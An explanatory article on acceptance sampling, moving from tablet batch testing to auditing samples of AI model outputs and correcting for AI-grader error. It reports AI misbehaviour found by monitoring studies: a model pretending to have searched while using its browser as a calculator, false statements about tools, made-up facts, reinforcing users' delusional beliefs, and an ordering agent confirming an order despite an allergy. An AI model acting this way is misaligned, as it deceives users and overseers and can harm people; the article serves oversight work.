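Sampling at equal intervals protects against a fault confined to one stretch of the run. If that stretch is 5% of the batch, thirty tablets drawn at random have a 21% chance of all missing it. Thirty equally spaced locations can't miss it, because the gaps between them are only about 3.4% of the run. The first ten tablets can still miss it, since their gaps are about 11%. A tablet from the faulty stretch only helps if its content is unusual enough to affect the result.

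With one tablet per location, nobody can separate differences between locations from differences among neighbouring tablets. ASTM's second sampling plan solves this by taking several tablets from each location. One of its two published designs uses three tablets from each of twenty locations. The maker calculates two quantities: the standard deviation of the twenty location means, and a pooled standard deviation of tablets within locations. With three tablets per location, the estimated variance of a single tablet is

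variance of the location means + ⅔ × variance within locations

The factor is two-thirds because each location mean averages three tablets, so the variation among the means already includes a third of the variation among neighbouring tablets.

Suppose the standard deviation within locations is 2.0. Chance alone would then give the location means a standard deviation of about 1.15, even if all locations were the same. A figure of 1.2 is therefore unremarkable, and ASTM's table accepts any overall mean from 90.4% to 109.6%. A figure of 1.6 suggests that the locations really do differ somewhat. The estimated variance of a single tablet becomes 2.56 + 2.67 = 5.23, a standard deviation of 2.3, and the permitted range for the mean narrows to between 91.5% and 108.5%. (This table uses 90% confidence, so its limits aren't directly comparable with the 95% limits above.)

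Larger differences between locations also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. For example, two batches might both have an overall standard deviation of 4 for single tablets. In the first, all the variation is among neighbouring tablets, while in the second, three-quarters of the variance is between locations. Sixty tablets from twenty locations estimate the first batch's mean as precisely as sixty independent tablets would. For the second batch, they are only as precise as 24 independent tablets, because tablets from the same location tend to be similar. A maker who treated them as sixty independent measurements would be overconfident in the estimate.

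The FDA recommends sampling by location when parts of a batch may give different results, and it expects makers to evaluate variation both within and between locations. Any differences between locations should be too small to affect the finished product's quality. A maker who finds a larger difference has a manufacturing problem to investigate, even if the overall standard deviation is acceptable.

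The same concern applies before the powder reaches the press. FDA's withdrawn draft recommended taking at least three samples from each of at least ten places in the blender, but evaluating only one from each place. The agency now recommends evaluating all of them to test whether results differ significantly by location. Sampling can also cause errors, because the usual tool, a probe called a powder thief, may disturb the powder or make it separate, though FDA accepts that it gives reliable results in many cases.

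### What process validation adds

Besides the release sample, evidence about a batch comes from process validation, the work a maker does to show that a manufacturing process consistently produces what it should. Validation covers the design of the process, studies of what makes the product vary, and full-scale batches made under normal conditions. Many people in the industry came to believe that three successful batches were enough, and FDA acknowledges that its past guidance encouraged this idea. FDA sets no minimum number, but the maker has to justify the number it chooses. Development studies count as evidence alongside the batches.

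In its 1980 policy guide, FDA wrote that makers must assure each batch's compliance by validation and controls as well as by testing the finished product. How much final testing a batch needs depends on how good the validation and controls are, and on the property being tested. In some cases a maker need not test every batch for every requirement in the pharmacopoeia.

Validation also gives the maker some idea of how often the process produces poor batches, which no sampling plan can do. A weak release test can therefore be reasonable for a process with a long record of uniform batches, but may be a bad choice for a new process.

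Zanon and colleagues designed their test for this setting. They propose it for continued process verification, the routine monitoring that follows successful validation, and take the 50% confidence level from earlier proposals for release testing at that stage. Their argument is weaker if the process has changed since validation. A new powder supplier or a worn part in the press could make the old record misleading, and a test with 50% confidence would be slow to reveal the problem.

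### Larger samples and recent proposals

In drug manufacturing, process analytical technology means measuring and controlling a process as it runs, including measuring large numbers of tablets on the production line. FDA encourages it for powder blends too, but expects makers to justify the number and positions of their probes. They also have to estimate how much powder each reading covers, because an average over a large amount could hide variation that would show up in single tablets.

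USP says that chapter 1099, its method for limiting outlying tablets in large samples, isn't a batch release test either. It cancelled a 2021 draft revision of the chapter and wrote a new one, published in 2025, partly to make clear that the chapter has no link to chapter 905. *Update of USP Chapter <1099> on Content Uniformity in Large Samples* describes the draft's use of Jeffreys' method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion. If none of 1,000 sampled tablets is outside the permitted range, the 95% interval for the proportion outside it in the whole batch is zero to about 0.25%. If one is outside, the upper limit is about 0.47%.

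Cholayudth (2025), in *Full Tolerance Coverage Method for Assessing Uniformity of Dosage Units*, objects that chapter 1099 and its European counterpart call for counting only the tablets outside 75% to 125%. Cholayudth proposes setting the limits at 85% and 115%, estimating the share of the batch between the mean and each limit, and adding the two shares, with the aim of a total close to 100%. This uses more of the information in the measurements. Cholayudth describes the purpose as ensuring that no tablet lies outside the limits, but an estimated share can't ensure that. A maker with thousands of measurements can also count the outlying tablets directly, so it has less reason to rely on a calculation from the mean and spread.

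Testing again after a poor first result gives a bad batch another chance of acceptance. *Parametric Tolerance Interval Test for Dissolution Testing of Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage* (Novick, LeBlond and Altan, 2025) addresses this problem in a proposed release test for how quickly tablets dissolve. The test has up to three stages, with cumulative totals of 6, 12 and 24 tablets. Three separate tests, each with a 5% risk of accepting a bad batch, would together carry more than 5% risk, so the proposed test divides the risk among the stages. One version allows about 0.01% at the first stage, 0.55% at the second and 4.8% at the third, with adjustments for the tablets the stages share, so that the overall risk is 5%. A batch therefore needs very strong results to pass early.

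Novick and colleagues also simulated data from skewed distributions and from distributions with heavier tails than the normal, and found that the test was robust to slight departures from normality. For larger departures, they suggest a Bayesian version that can use a different distribution. Their results don't apply directly to content uniformity, which has both an upper and a lower limit, but the risk from repeated testing is the same.

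*Proposed new USP Chapter <1095> Batch Release Testing for Ensuring Compliance* describes a draft chapter that USP published in 2021. Because chapter 905 is commonly used as a release test, the draft sets out an approach meant to ensure that tablets on the market will meet chapter 905's requirements. It includes a section on "parametric batch release". It isn't clear whether USP has since adopted or dropped the proposal, but adoption wouldn't make the method compulsory, because USP chapters numbered from 1000 to 1999 are for information only.

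## Deciding which outputs the verdict covers

Tablets come off the press as separate objects, and one production run makes one batch. An AI model's outputs are less neatly divided, so the auditor has to decide what counts as one unit and which units belong to the lot. Both decisions affect the defect rate, even though the outputs stay the same. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) asks what "50 per cent wool" means on a blanket's label. It could mean half wool in each blanket or half wool over a month's production, and it isn't clear whether a blanket with all its wool in the bottom half would qualify.

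### One reply, one conversation or one task

The smallest practical unit is a single reply. A larger unit is a whole conversation or, for an AI agent that works in many steps, a completed task.

Suppose a log holds 100 conversations, 90 with two replies each and ten with 32, which makes 500 replies. Ten replies, or 2%, are defective. The share of conversations with a defect is 10% if each long conversation contains one defective reply, but only 1% if all ten are in the same conversation. If every conversation has m replies and a fraction p of all replies is defective, the share of conversations with at least one defective reply lies between p and mp. With 20 replies per conversation and 0.1% of replies defective, that share could be from 0.1% to 2%.

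For agents, the rate per task can also be lower than the rate per step. An agent that makes 30 errors in 50 tasks of 20 steps each has an error rate of 3% per step. If it corrects 29 of the errors before finishing and the other spoils a task, 2% of tasks are defective.

The right unit depends on the harm the audit is meant to find. A wrong drug dose in one reply can hurt someone whatever the rest of the conversation contains. Other harms build up gradually. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might distort a user's beliefs about reality. Such distortion usually escalated as the conversation went on. Their grading instructions therefore cover how often the model endorses doubtful beliefs, which an auditor couldn't judge from a single reply.

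By contrast, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had their graders label only the last reply in each conversation. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply, so a single reply is the natural unit.

Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a user may act on the model's advice, regret it and never return to the chat to say so.

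### Defining a lot that someone can list

An auditor must be able to list everything in a lot, so "the model's answers" is too broad a definition. A workable definition is all replies that one model version gave under one system prompt during one week. (A system prompt is the standing instructions that a business gives the model before any user writes to it.) If the unit is a conversation, the definition also needs a rule for conversations that cross from one week into the next. Williams and colleagues date each conversation by its last user message. An auditor who follows this rule should work from a fixed copy of the log, because a user who reopens an old conversation would otherwise move it into a later lot.

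A new lot should begin whenever a change could affect the answers, just as a new production run starts a new batch of tablets. New weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the clearest example, but a changed system prompt, a new tool or a different safety filter can matter too. Williams and colleagues found that the software around a model can make a large difference. They studied calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in live use was 35.2. They attributed the error mainly to differences between their test software and the live system.

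Combining several models in one lot can hide a bad one. The sample from Sharma and colleagues includes eight versions of Claude, and 0.076% of its conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. One older version, Claude 3.5 Haiku, handled about 2.5% of the traffic. The overall figure would be the same if every version had a rate of 0.076%, or if Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rate of about 3% and the others had none. A random sample still supports a verdict on the mixture, because the probabilities come from the random draw, but that verdict doesn't apply to each version separately.

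Long periods can also hide differences. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates in earlier GPT-5 models typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain part of this variation.

Smaller lots give more specific verdicts but require judging more outputs overall, because the sample size barely depends on the size of the lot. If a business has 20 system prompts and applies the 88-unit plan to each one every week, it has to judge 1,760 outputs a week, compared with 88 for a single combined lot.

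### Last week's log and next week's replies

Deming distinguishes enumerative studies, which lead to action on a fixed set of things, from analytic studies, which lead to action on the process that produced them. Assaying samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing varieties of wheat to choose which to plant next year is analytic. Deming tells the two apart by imagining that every unit is examined. This would settle an enumerative question, apart from errors in the examination, but even a complete check of last week's product would not settle what the process will make next.

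Deming (1942), in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, separated predictions about existing product from predictions about product that may not yet exist. He notes that Dodge and Romig clearly recognised the distinction in their inspection tables. A Statistics Canada review, *Sample survey theory and methods*, also credits a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan with the distinction.

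Tablet testing is mostly enumerative. The whole batch exists when the laboratory tests it, and the maker is deciding whether to sell those same tablets. A chatbot's replies have usually reached their users before anyone can sample the log. A verdict on last week's replies can still help a business decide whether to send corrections or pay a supplier for that week's work. More often the business is deciding whether to keep the model running, which depends on replies the model hasn't produced yet.

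Last week's sample can help to answer that question only with a further premise: next week's prompts will be a similar mix, and the model and its software will handle each kind of prompt as they did before. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of traffic on each topic, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the defect rates within those topics, then

overall defect rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

and the premise is that neither the shares nor the rates change much.

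The consumer's risk of a sampling plan doesn't allow for the chance that this premise is false. According to Deming, nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because there are no data on future conditions. Judgments about those conditions have to rest on knowledge of the subject. Deming once worked with a railway where two years of tests had shown that the weight of iron ore in each car hardly depended on the number of cars in the train. The result was useful for planning because the engineers were confident that the next year would be similar, which they couldn't have learned from statistical theory.

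Deming also describes a letter in which an airline wrote that nine new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. Past tests can't cover every future condition, so Deming began requiring experts to specify the range of conditions in advance and to explain that the results held only within that range. The equivalent for an AI audit is to report the dates, users, topics and software that the sample covered.

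### A product launch that brings in new users

Suppose 90% of an assistant's conversations are about software, with a defect rate of 0.5%, and 10% are about relationships, with a defect rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%. The company then launches a phone app that doubles the traffic, and 70% of the new conversations are about relationships. Conversations about relationships now make up 40% of the total, which raises the overall rate to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5% = 2.5%, although nobody has changed the model.

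Under the 88-unit plan, the chance of passing drops from 94% to 62%. A pass in the week before the launch could have been correct for that week's outputs and still be a poor predictor of the quality of the next week's.

Differences between topics can be even larger in real traffic. Sharma and colleagues rated about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For software development, the figure was below 1%.

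The auditor can check the two parts of the premise separately. Topic counts from the app's first days show whether the mix has changed. If it has, the auditor can apply the old defect rates to the new mix, which predicts an overall rate of 2.5% in this example. A fresh sample then shows whether the rates within each topic have changed too, as they might if new users ask riskier questions on the same subjects. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that high-risk topics became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and that problems also became more common within those topics, but they couldn't determine why.

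Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how far a change in prompts can shift the results. Using the same test software, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its predecessor's users and to conversations from its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the change of prompts alone would have made their forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is reassuring for a routine model update, but the actual rate could still be 2.5% when the forecast is 1%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that past traffic may be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season.

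### Outputs missing from the log

The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. An output that isn't on the list can't be selected, so the verdict doesn't cover it. For a chatbot, the missing outputs may include chats that users deleted and chats from customers who don't let the developer keep their data. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists an August 2026 OpenAI announcement titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models". If a provider retains nothing, it has no log to sample afterwards. It may also have no record of what a model produces on a customer's own computers. The customer could audit those outputs, but as a separate lot.

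Missing outputs can leave the overall defect rate very uncertain. Suppose the log contains 80% of a model's replies and 1% of those are defective. If the auditor knows nothing about the other 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. If the missing replies are twice as likely to be defective as the logged ones, it is 1.2%. The missing replies may well differ from the logged ones, since people have more reason to delete a sensitive conversation than a request for a recipe.

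The simplest solution is to limit the verdict to replies in the log. Another is to select replies as the model produces them, before anyone can delete them. Deming mentions this method for sets of unknown size. Each unit has a fixed probability of selection as it appears, much as an inspector can sample coal from a conveyor belt when most of the pile is out of reach. The method works only if the auditor is allowed to examine the replies. Privacy rules may forbid that or allow only automatic grading, which is how Sharma and colleagues processed their conversations.

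Outside auditors face a bigger gap because they usually can't see private logs. If a developer does give them a log, they need protection against tampering. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that it expected such chats to under-represent sensitive uses and current habits. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough estimate, but not for a verdict on any company's log.

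### Rates that developers have published

Both research teams have published rates from live traffic.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | Reply |
| Traffic | Consumer use of Claude.ai | ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Dates | 12–19 December 2025 | 12–26 March 2026 |
| Sample | 1,499,397 conversations | About 700,000 conversations |
| Examples, per 100,000 units | Severe potential to distort reality: 76; signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief: 48 | Made-up facts: 322; false statements about tools: 207; harassment: 63; reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs: 5.2 |

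The OpenAI sample includes only users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and traffic from other companies' software. Williams and colleagues say their rates are most representative of this filtered traffic.

For the Claude sample, a smaller model first screened out about 93% of conversations as irrelevant or malicious, and a stronger model graded the rest. In a separate check, the screening step removed about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated as moderate or severe. This loss lowers the published rates somewhat, although grading errors could raise or lower them.

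Comparing the two companies using these figures would be a mistake. The 76 cases of severe potential to distort reality are nearly fifteen times the 5.2 cases of reinforcing delusional and similar beliefs, but the first figure is a rate per conversation and the second a rate per reply. If conversations had about fifteen replies each and no conversation contained more than one defective reply, the difference in units would account for the whole gap. The standards also differ, because the Claude study counted overconfident claims about what other people think or feel, which needn't involve a delusion.

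### Proposals for auditing agents' work

Auditing an agent's work can be closer to tablet testing than auditing chat is, because a business can often hold the work back until it has a verdict. For example, a coding agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program that someone can review before adding it. However, *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, cites a study in which 61% of agents' pull requests to popular open-source projects had no recorded review.

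The post proposes dividing each workflow's output into lots, such as one week of routine software updates or one day's summaries of support requests. The business chooses an acceptance quality limit, the worst defect rate it will routinely tolerate, and takes the sample size from standard inspection tables. If a lot fails, people review the rest of it and check the workflow's recent accepted work.

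This is a sensible use of the method, but an acceptance quality limit is easy to misread. The post suggests a limit of 0.1% for incorrect refund decisions, and elsewhere gives a sample size of 125 for a lot of 3,200. Even a plan that allowed no defectives in the sample would have a 28% chance of accepting a lot with 1% incorrect refunds, ten times the limit. The limit describes work that should usually pass, so a business that needs protection against bad lots also has to set a consumer's risk. A random sample from mixed workflows still supports a verdict on the combined lot, so the post overstates the problem when it says that mixing them "destroys the statistics", but separate lots are more useful for finding the workflow at fault.

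Related methods differ in what their results cover. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies acceptance sampling to labelled datasets, which make good lots because they are finite and complete, and because the buyer will use those same labels. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the failure rate in a fixed set, which should consist of inputs the model received in use. Its experiments, however, used standard datasets and a small model that classifies text as positive or negative.

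*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly samples a system's answers to each question and certifies how reliably the top-ranked answer is acceptable. A user who receives one answer may not get the top-ranked one, so the certificate doesn't directly cover what that user sees. Despite the title, the experiments used single questions and answers, not long agent tasks.

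*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) combines sampling with capability analysis, a manufacturing method for judging whether a process can stay within its specification. After a trial on two AI products, four practitioners judged the approach suitable, but their approval isn't evidence that the results would hold for later outputs.

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents built simulation models of physical systems, and every model went through acceptance checks, not just a sample. The checks included comparisons with measurements and with a physical law. For a drive train, the models that passed had at least thirteen different internal structures and gave different results beyond the range of the measurements. Checking every model showed that those that passed worked under the measured conditions, but not which of them an engineer could rely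 on elsewhere.

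## Defining a defective output and checking the grader

An assay measures a tablet's drug content, and a second laboratory using the same validated method should get nearly the same result. Most AI outputs can't be measured this way, so a grader, either a person or another AI model, compares each output with a written standard and decides whether it is defective. If the standard is vague or the grader is unreliable, the auditor can wrongly accept or reject a lot even with a well-drawn sample.

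### Writing the standard

Graders apply a standard more consistently when it is a question with a checkable answer, so "Does the reply recommend more than the maximum dose on the drug's label?" is a better standard than "Is this good medical advice?"

Defects also differ in severity. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), AI graders first decided whether a translation from Pali, an ancient Indian language, contained an error, then rated the error's severity. A minor error was worth correcting but didn't materially mislead the reader about the passage's main meaning. A major error changed the meaning, left out essential content or did similar damage.

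Each class of defect can have its own limit, and one sample can test them all. Suppose at most 1% of outputs may have critical defects and at most 5% defects that are major or worse, with a consumer's risk of 5% for each limit. The lot then passes if a sample of 299 outputs has none with critical defects and at most eight with defects that are major or worse. A single 5% limit on all defects would let the lot pass even if eight outputs in the sample had critical defects.

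Severity classes give graders more chances to disagree. In a related study, *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), three AI graders voted on 300 translations that a human had already labelled. The vote caught 51% of all errors and 67% of the major ones. The graders rated the remaining major errors as minor and some minor errors as major. The total number of major errors was right only because these mistakes cancelled out.

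The standard should settle borderline cases before grading starts. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) audited AI-written programs that analyse electricity grids, and decided ten borderline cases in advance. For example, they accepted a program that merely used different names from the reference program, but counted a program as defective if it skipped a change the user had asked for, even if the change made no difference to the answer. A trial on 20 programs still led to seven amendments.

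In the main audit, 38 of the 610 outputs couldn't be judged because the task was ambiguous or didn't fully determine the answer. Wu and colleagues left these out of their error rates. An acceptance plan also needs a rule for such cases, because if 6% of outputs are undecidable, counting them as defective would make almost any lot fail a 1% limit on defects.

### What the grader needs to see

The same text can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested their company's agent for ordering food and drink. In one test the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reply confirming the order looks fine on its own, but it may be dangerous if the cart contains dairy.

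CASE-Bench, a 2025 dataset, pairs each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 people judged each pair. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses the dataset but leaves out four of its 45 categories. In one of those four, people judged every request unsafe whatever the context, and in the other three, context made little difference.

A grader therefore needs the system prompt, the earlier messages, and any files or tool results the model used. It is less clear how the grader should treat later messages. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations, the grader judges each reply on the information available when the model wrote it, so later evidence can't make an earlier reply unsafe and a later correction doesn't excuse unsafe advice. This rule makes sense because the user may act before the correction arrives.

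Even a grader that sees the full conversation needs categories that cover the faults it finds. The AI grader in the ordering system scored only whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised its service. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, half of which fitted none of these categories. In one set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or in order confirmation, but filed nearly all of them under brand tone.

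None of those notes affected the verdict, because the software that passed or failed each conversation didn't use the grader's scores. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a batch of 100 conversations where people confirmed 23 distinct defects, it flagged nothing. An auditor should therefore test every step from output to recorded verdict.

### Counting defects or averaging scores

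For most audits, counting defects is safer than averaging scores and using a variables plan, even though many AI graders can give a score from 1 to 10. If 990 replies score 9 and ten dangerous ones score 1, the average is 8.92. A thousand harmless but slightly dull replies could have the same average.

A grader's score also lacks the fixed units of an assay. Going from 90% to 95% of a tablet's label claim adds the same amount of drug as going from 95% to 100%, but the step from 3 to 4 on a grader's scale may mean a much larger change in quality than the step from 8 to 9.

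A continuous score is justified when it measures something real, repeated measurements agree, and harm increases gradually with the value. Response time and the percentage error in a numerical forecast are good examples. A variables plan also needs evidence that the assumed distribution holds near the limit. Averages are useful for comparing the typical quality of two model versions, but they don't measure how many outputs are unacceptable.

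### How grader errors change the verdict

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of defective outputs it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs it clears. (Some of the studies below treat a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.) If a fraction p of outputs is defective, then

flagged rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

A grader's flags include both real defects and false flags. If 0.5% of the outputs in a lot are defective, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will correctly flag 0.45% of all outputs and wrongly flag 0.995%. It therefore flags about 1.4% of outputs, and over two-thirds of those flags are wrong.

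Now suppose the limit is 1% defective and the auditor uses the zero-defect plan with 299 units. The lot is within the limit, but the chance that none of the 299 outputs gets a flag is 0.98555^299, or 1.3%, so the plan rejects the lot about 99% of the time. Even with a perfect grader, the plan would reject this lot about 78% of the time, because one defect in the sample is enough for rejection. But with this grader, it would reject even a lot with no defects 95% of the time.

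People can fix this by checking every flagged output and clearing the false flags. In a sample of about 300 from this lot, they would have to read only four or five outputs. But this check doesn't find the defects the grader missed. At the 1% limit, the grader catches defects in only 0.9% of outputs, so the sample size n has to satisfy (1 − 0.009)^n ≤ 0.05. That raises n from 299 to 332. With a sensitivity of 50%, n would have to be 598.

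This calculation requires knowing the grader's sensitivity, which auditors can't estimate from flagged outputs alone because those exclude the defects the grader missed. They have to run the grader on outputs already known to be defective. At a defect rate of 0.5%, they would have to read about 10,000 random outputs to find 50 defective ones. They can use known defects from elsewhere instead, but then they have to assume that the grader catches those as often as it catches the deployed model's defects.

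### Working back to the true defect rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the example, it converts the flagged rate of 1.445% back to the true defect rate of 0.5%.

The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used AI to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that people were vulnerable. The AI found signs of homelessness in 9.7% of incidents, but the corrected estimate was 2.9%. In other cases the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A scanner in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flagged 26.1% of add-ons for AI agents as having security weaknesses, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%. With its specificity of 94.2%, the scanner would have flagged about 6.6% of the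 add-ons even if only 1% had been vulnerable.

For rare defects, the correction can fail completely. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence of about one in a thousand, false positives outnumber true ones unless specificity is nearly perfect. With 90% sensitivity, specificity would have to exceed 99.9%. The study applied the correction only within a preselected group of reports, 78% of which were true cases, so the estimate is stable for that group but doesn't count cases outside it. The formula also can't recover the true rate when the flagged rate is zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their ordering agent.

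### When the error rates are themselves estimates

An auditor has to know the grader's specificity very precisely. If the grader flags 1.445% of outputs and its specificity is 99%, then 0.5% of outputs are defective. If the specificity is really 99.5%, the same flagged rate means that 1.06% are defective, which is over the limit. If it is just under 98.6%, every flag could be false.

Calibration sets, the outputs that both people and the grader have judged, are often too small to measure the grader's error rates precisely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI grader looked for similar pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers. It was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which is compatible with a specificity from about 91% to 99%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew values for the sensitivity and specificity from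 their likely ranges and recalculated the result. They also had to assume, without testing it, that the same error rates applied to pairs of human comments.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes all the sources of sampling error. With f for the flagged rate among n AI-graded outputs, and a calibration set of m₁ defective and m₀ sound outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

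[f(1 − f)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Grading more outputs with AI shrinks only the first term. Suppose the grader in the example judges 10,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 100 defective and 1,000 sound ones. The corrected rate is then 0.5%, plus or minus about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term.

An accept-or-reject decision can allow for the same uncertainty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the defect rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lowers it to allow for sampling error in both the lot and the calibration set. In the example, a 1% limit on defects corresponds to a flagged rate of 1.89%. If the auditor knew the grader's error rates exactly, a sample of 10,000 would pass at a flagged rate below 1.67%, and the lot with 0.5% defective would pass about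 97% of the time. With error rates estimated from the 1,100 calibration outputs, the threshold drops to about 1.33%, and the same lot passes only about a third of the time. Uncertainty about the grader therefore raises the producer's risk, while the consumer's risk stays near 5%.

### Does an AI grader save human work?

If people have to label outputs to check the grader, they could judge the sample themselves instead. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared these options by having eight AI models grade one another's answers to exam questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of grader and answerer would have reduced the number of human labels needed on a text-based test, and none would have on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as judging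 the answers directly. When most answers are correct, a grader can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything.

Lee and colleagues found that none of seven AI graders would have saved labels on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, though one did on an easier benchmark. Their results also imply that, at a defect rate of 1%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity saves labels only if both exceed about 99%.

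A different correction can do better. Prediction-powered inference starts with the flagged rate for the whole lot. It then subtracts the average difference between the AI's verdicts and people's verdicts on a random subset. A tuned version gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the untuned method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these figures for the example grader and a 0.5% defect rate, assuming unlimited AI grading:

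| Method | Human labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|
| People judge a random sample | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 2,600 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 2,100 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | about 720 |

The tuned method needs the fewest labels, but people must label a random sample from the same lot. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the calibration set has a different defect rate from the lot. They also show that the older correction stays unbiased if the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the lot. Auditors often fill calibration sets with known defects, which makes the defect rates differ.

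### Graders that do better on some prompts than others

The grader's error rates may differ between the two, though. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of sound replies about software and 3% of sound replies about relationships. If 10% of the traffic is about relationships, the grader's overall false-flag rate is 0.75%. If that share rises to 40%, the rate doubles to 1.5%. An auditor who kept using the 0.75% figure would estimate that 1.3% of outputs were defective when the true rate was still 0.5% for both topics.

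One remedy, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each kind of prompt, then combine the corrected results, weighted by each kind's share of the traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends another, which is to check the grader on a subsample drawn by the same random method as the audit. A convenient set of easy examples would make the grader look better than it is.

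A grader's error rates can also change with the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3's actual accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but one AI grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both results with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its Se + Sp − 1, which is zero for a grader no better than chance, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model. An auditor should likewise recheck the grader when a new version of the audited model is released.

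Better graders reduce these problems but don't eliminate them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest grader changed its preference 32% of the time when researchers swapped the order of two answers, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. A majority vote among copies of the same model helped less than expected, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Even panels of different models did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

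### Testing a model against blinded experts

All these corrections treat human verdicts as correct, so the people giving them shouldn't be influenced by the AI. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes using blinding, a safeguard borrowed from medicine, to audit models that decide which pathology reports describe tumours that belong in British Columbia's cancer registry. Experts and models judged the same random sample of reports, and the experts couldn't see any earlier classification.

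They designed the audit as an equivalence trial, which assumes that the model and the experts differ by at least a set margin and requires evidence to reject that assumption. For a margin of 2 percentage points, an expected accuracy of 98%, a 5% significance level and 97.5% power, their formula gave a sample of 1,506 reports. They divided the sample into twelve monthly portions to make the work manageable.

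The first model had identified 98% of reportable tumours correctly in development tests, but only 85% in the audit. Its accuracy on non-reportable tumours fell from 90% to 70%. The team traced the failure partly to unrepresentative training data and built a replacement, which passed.

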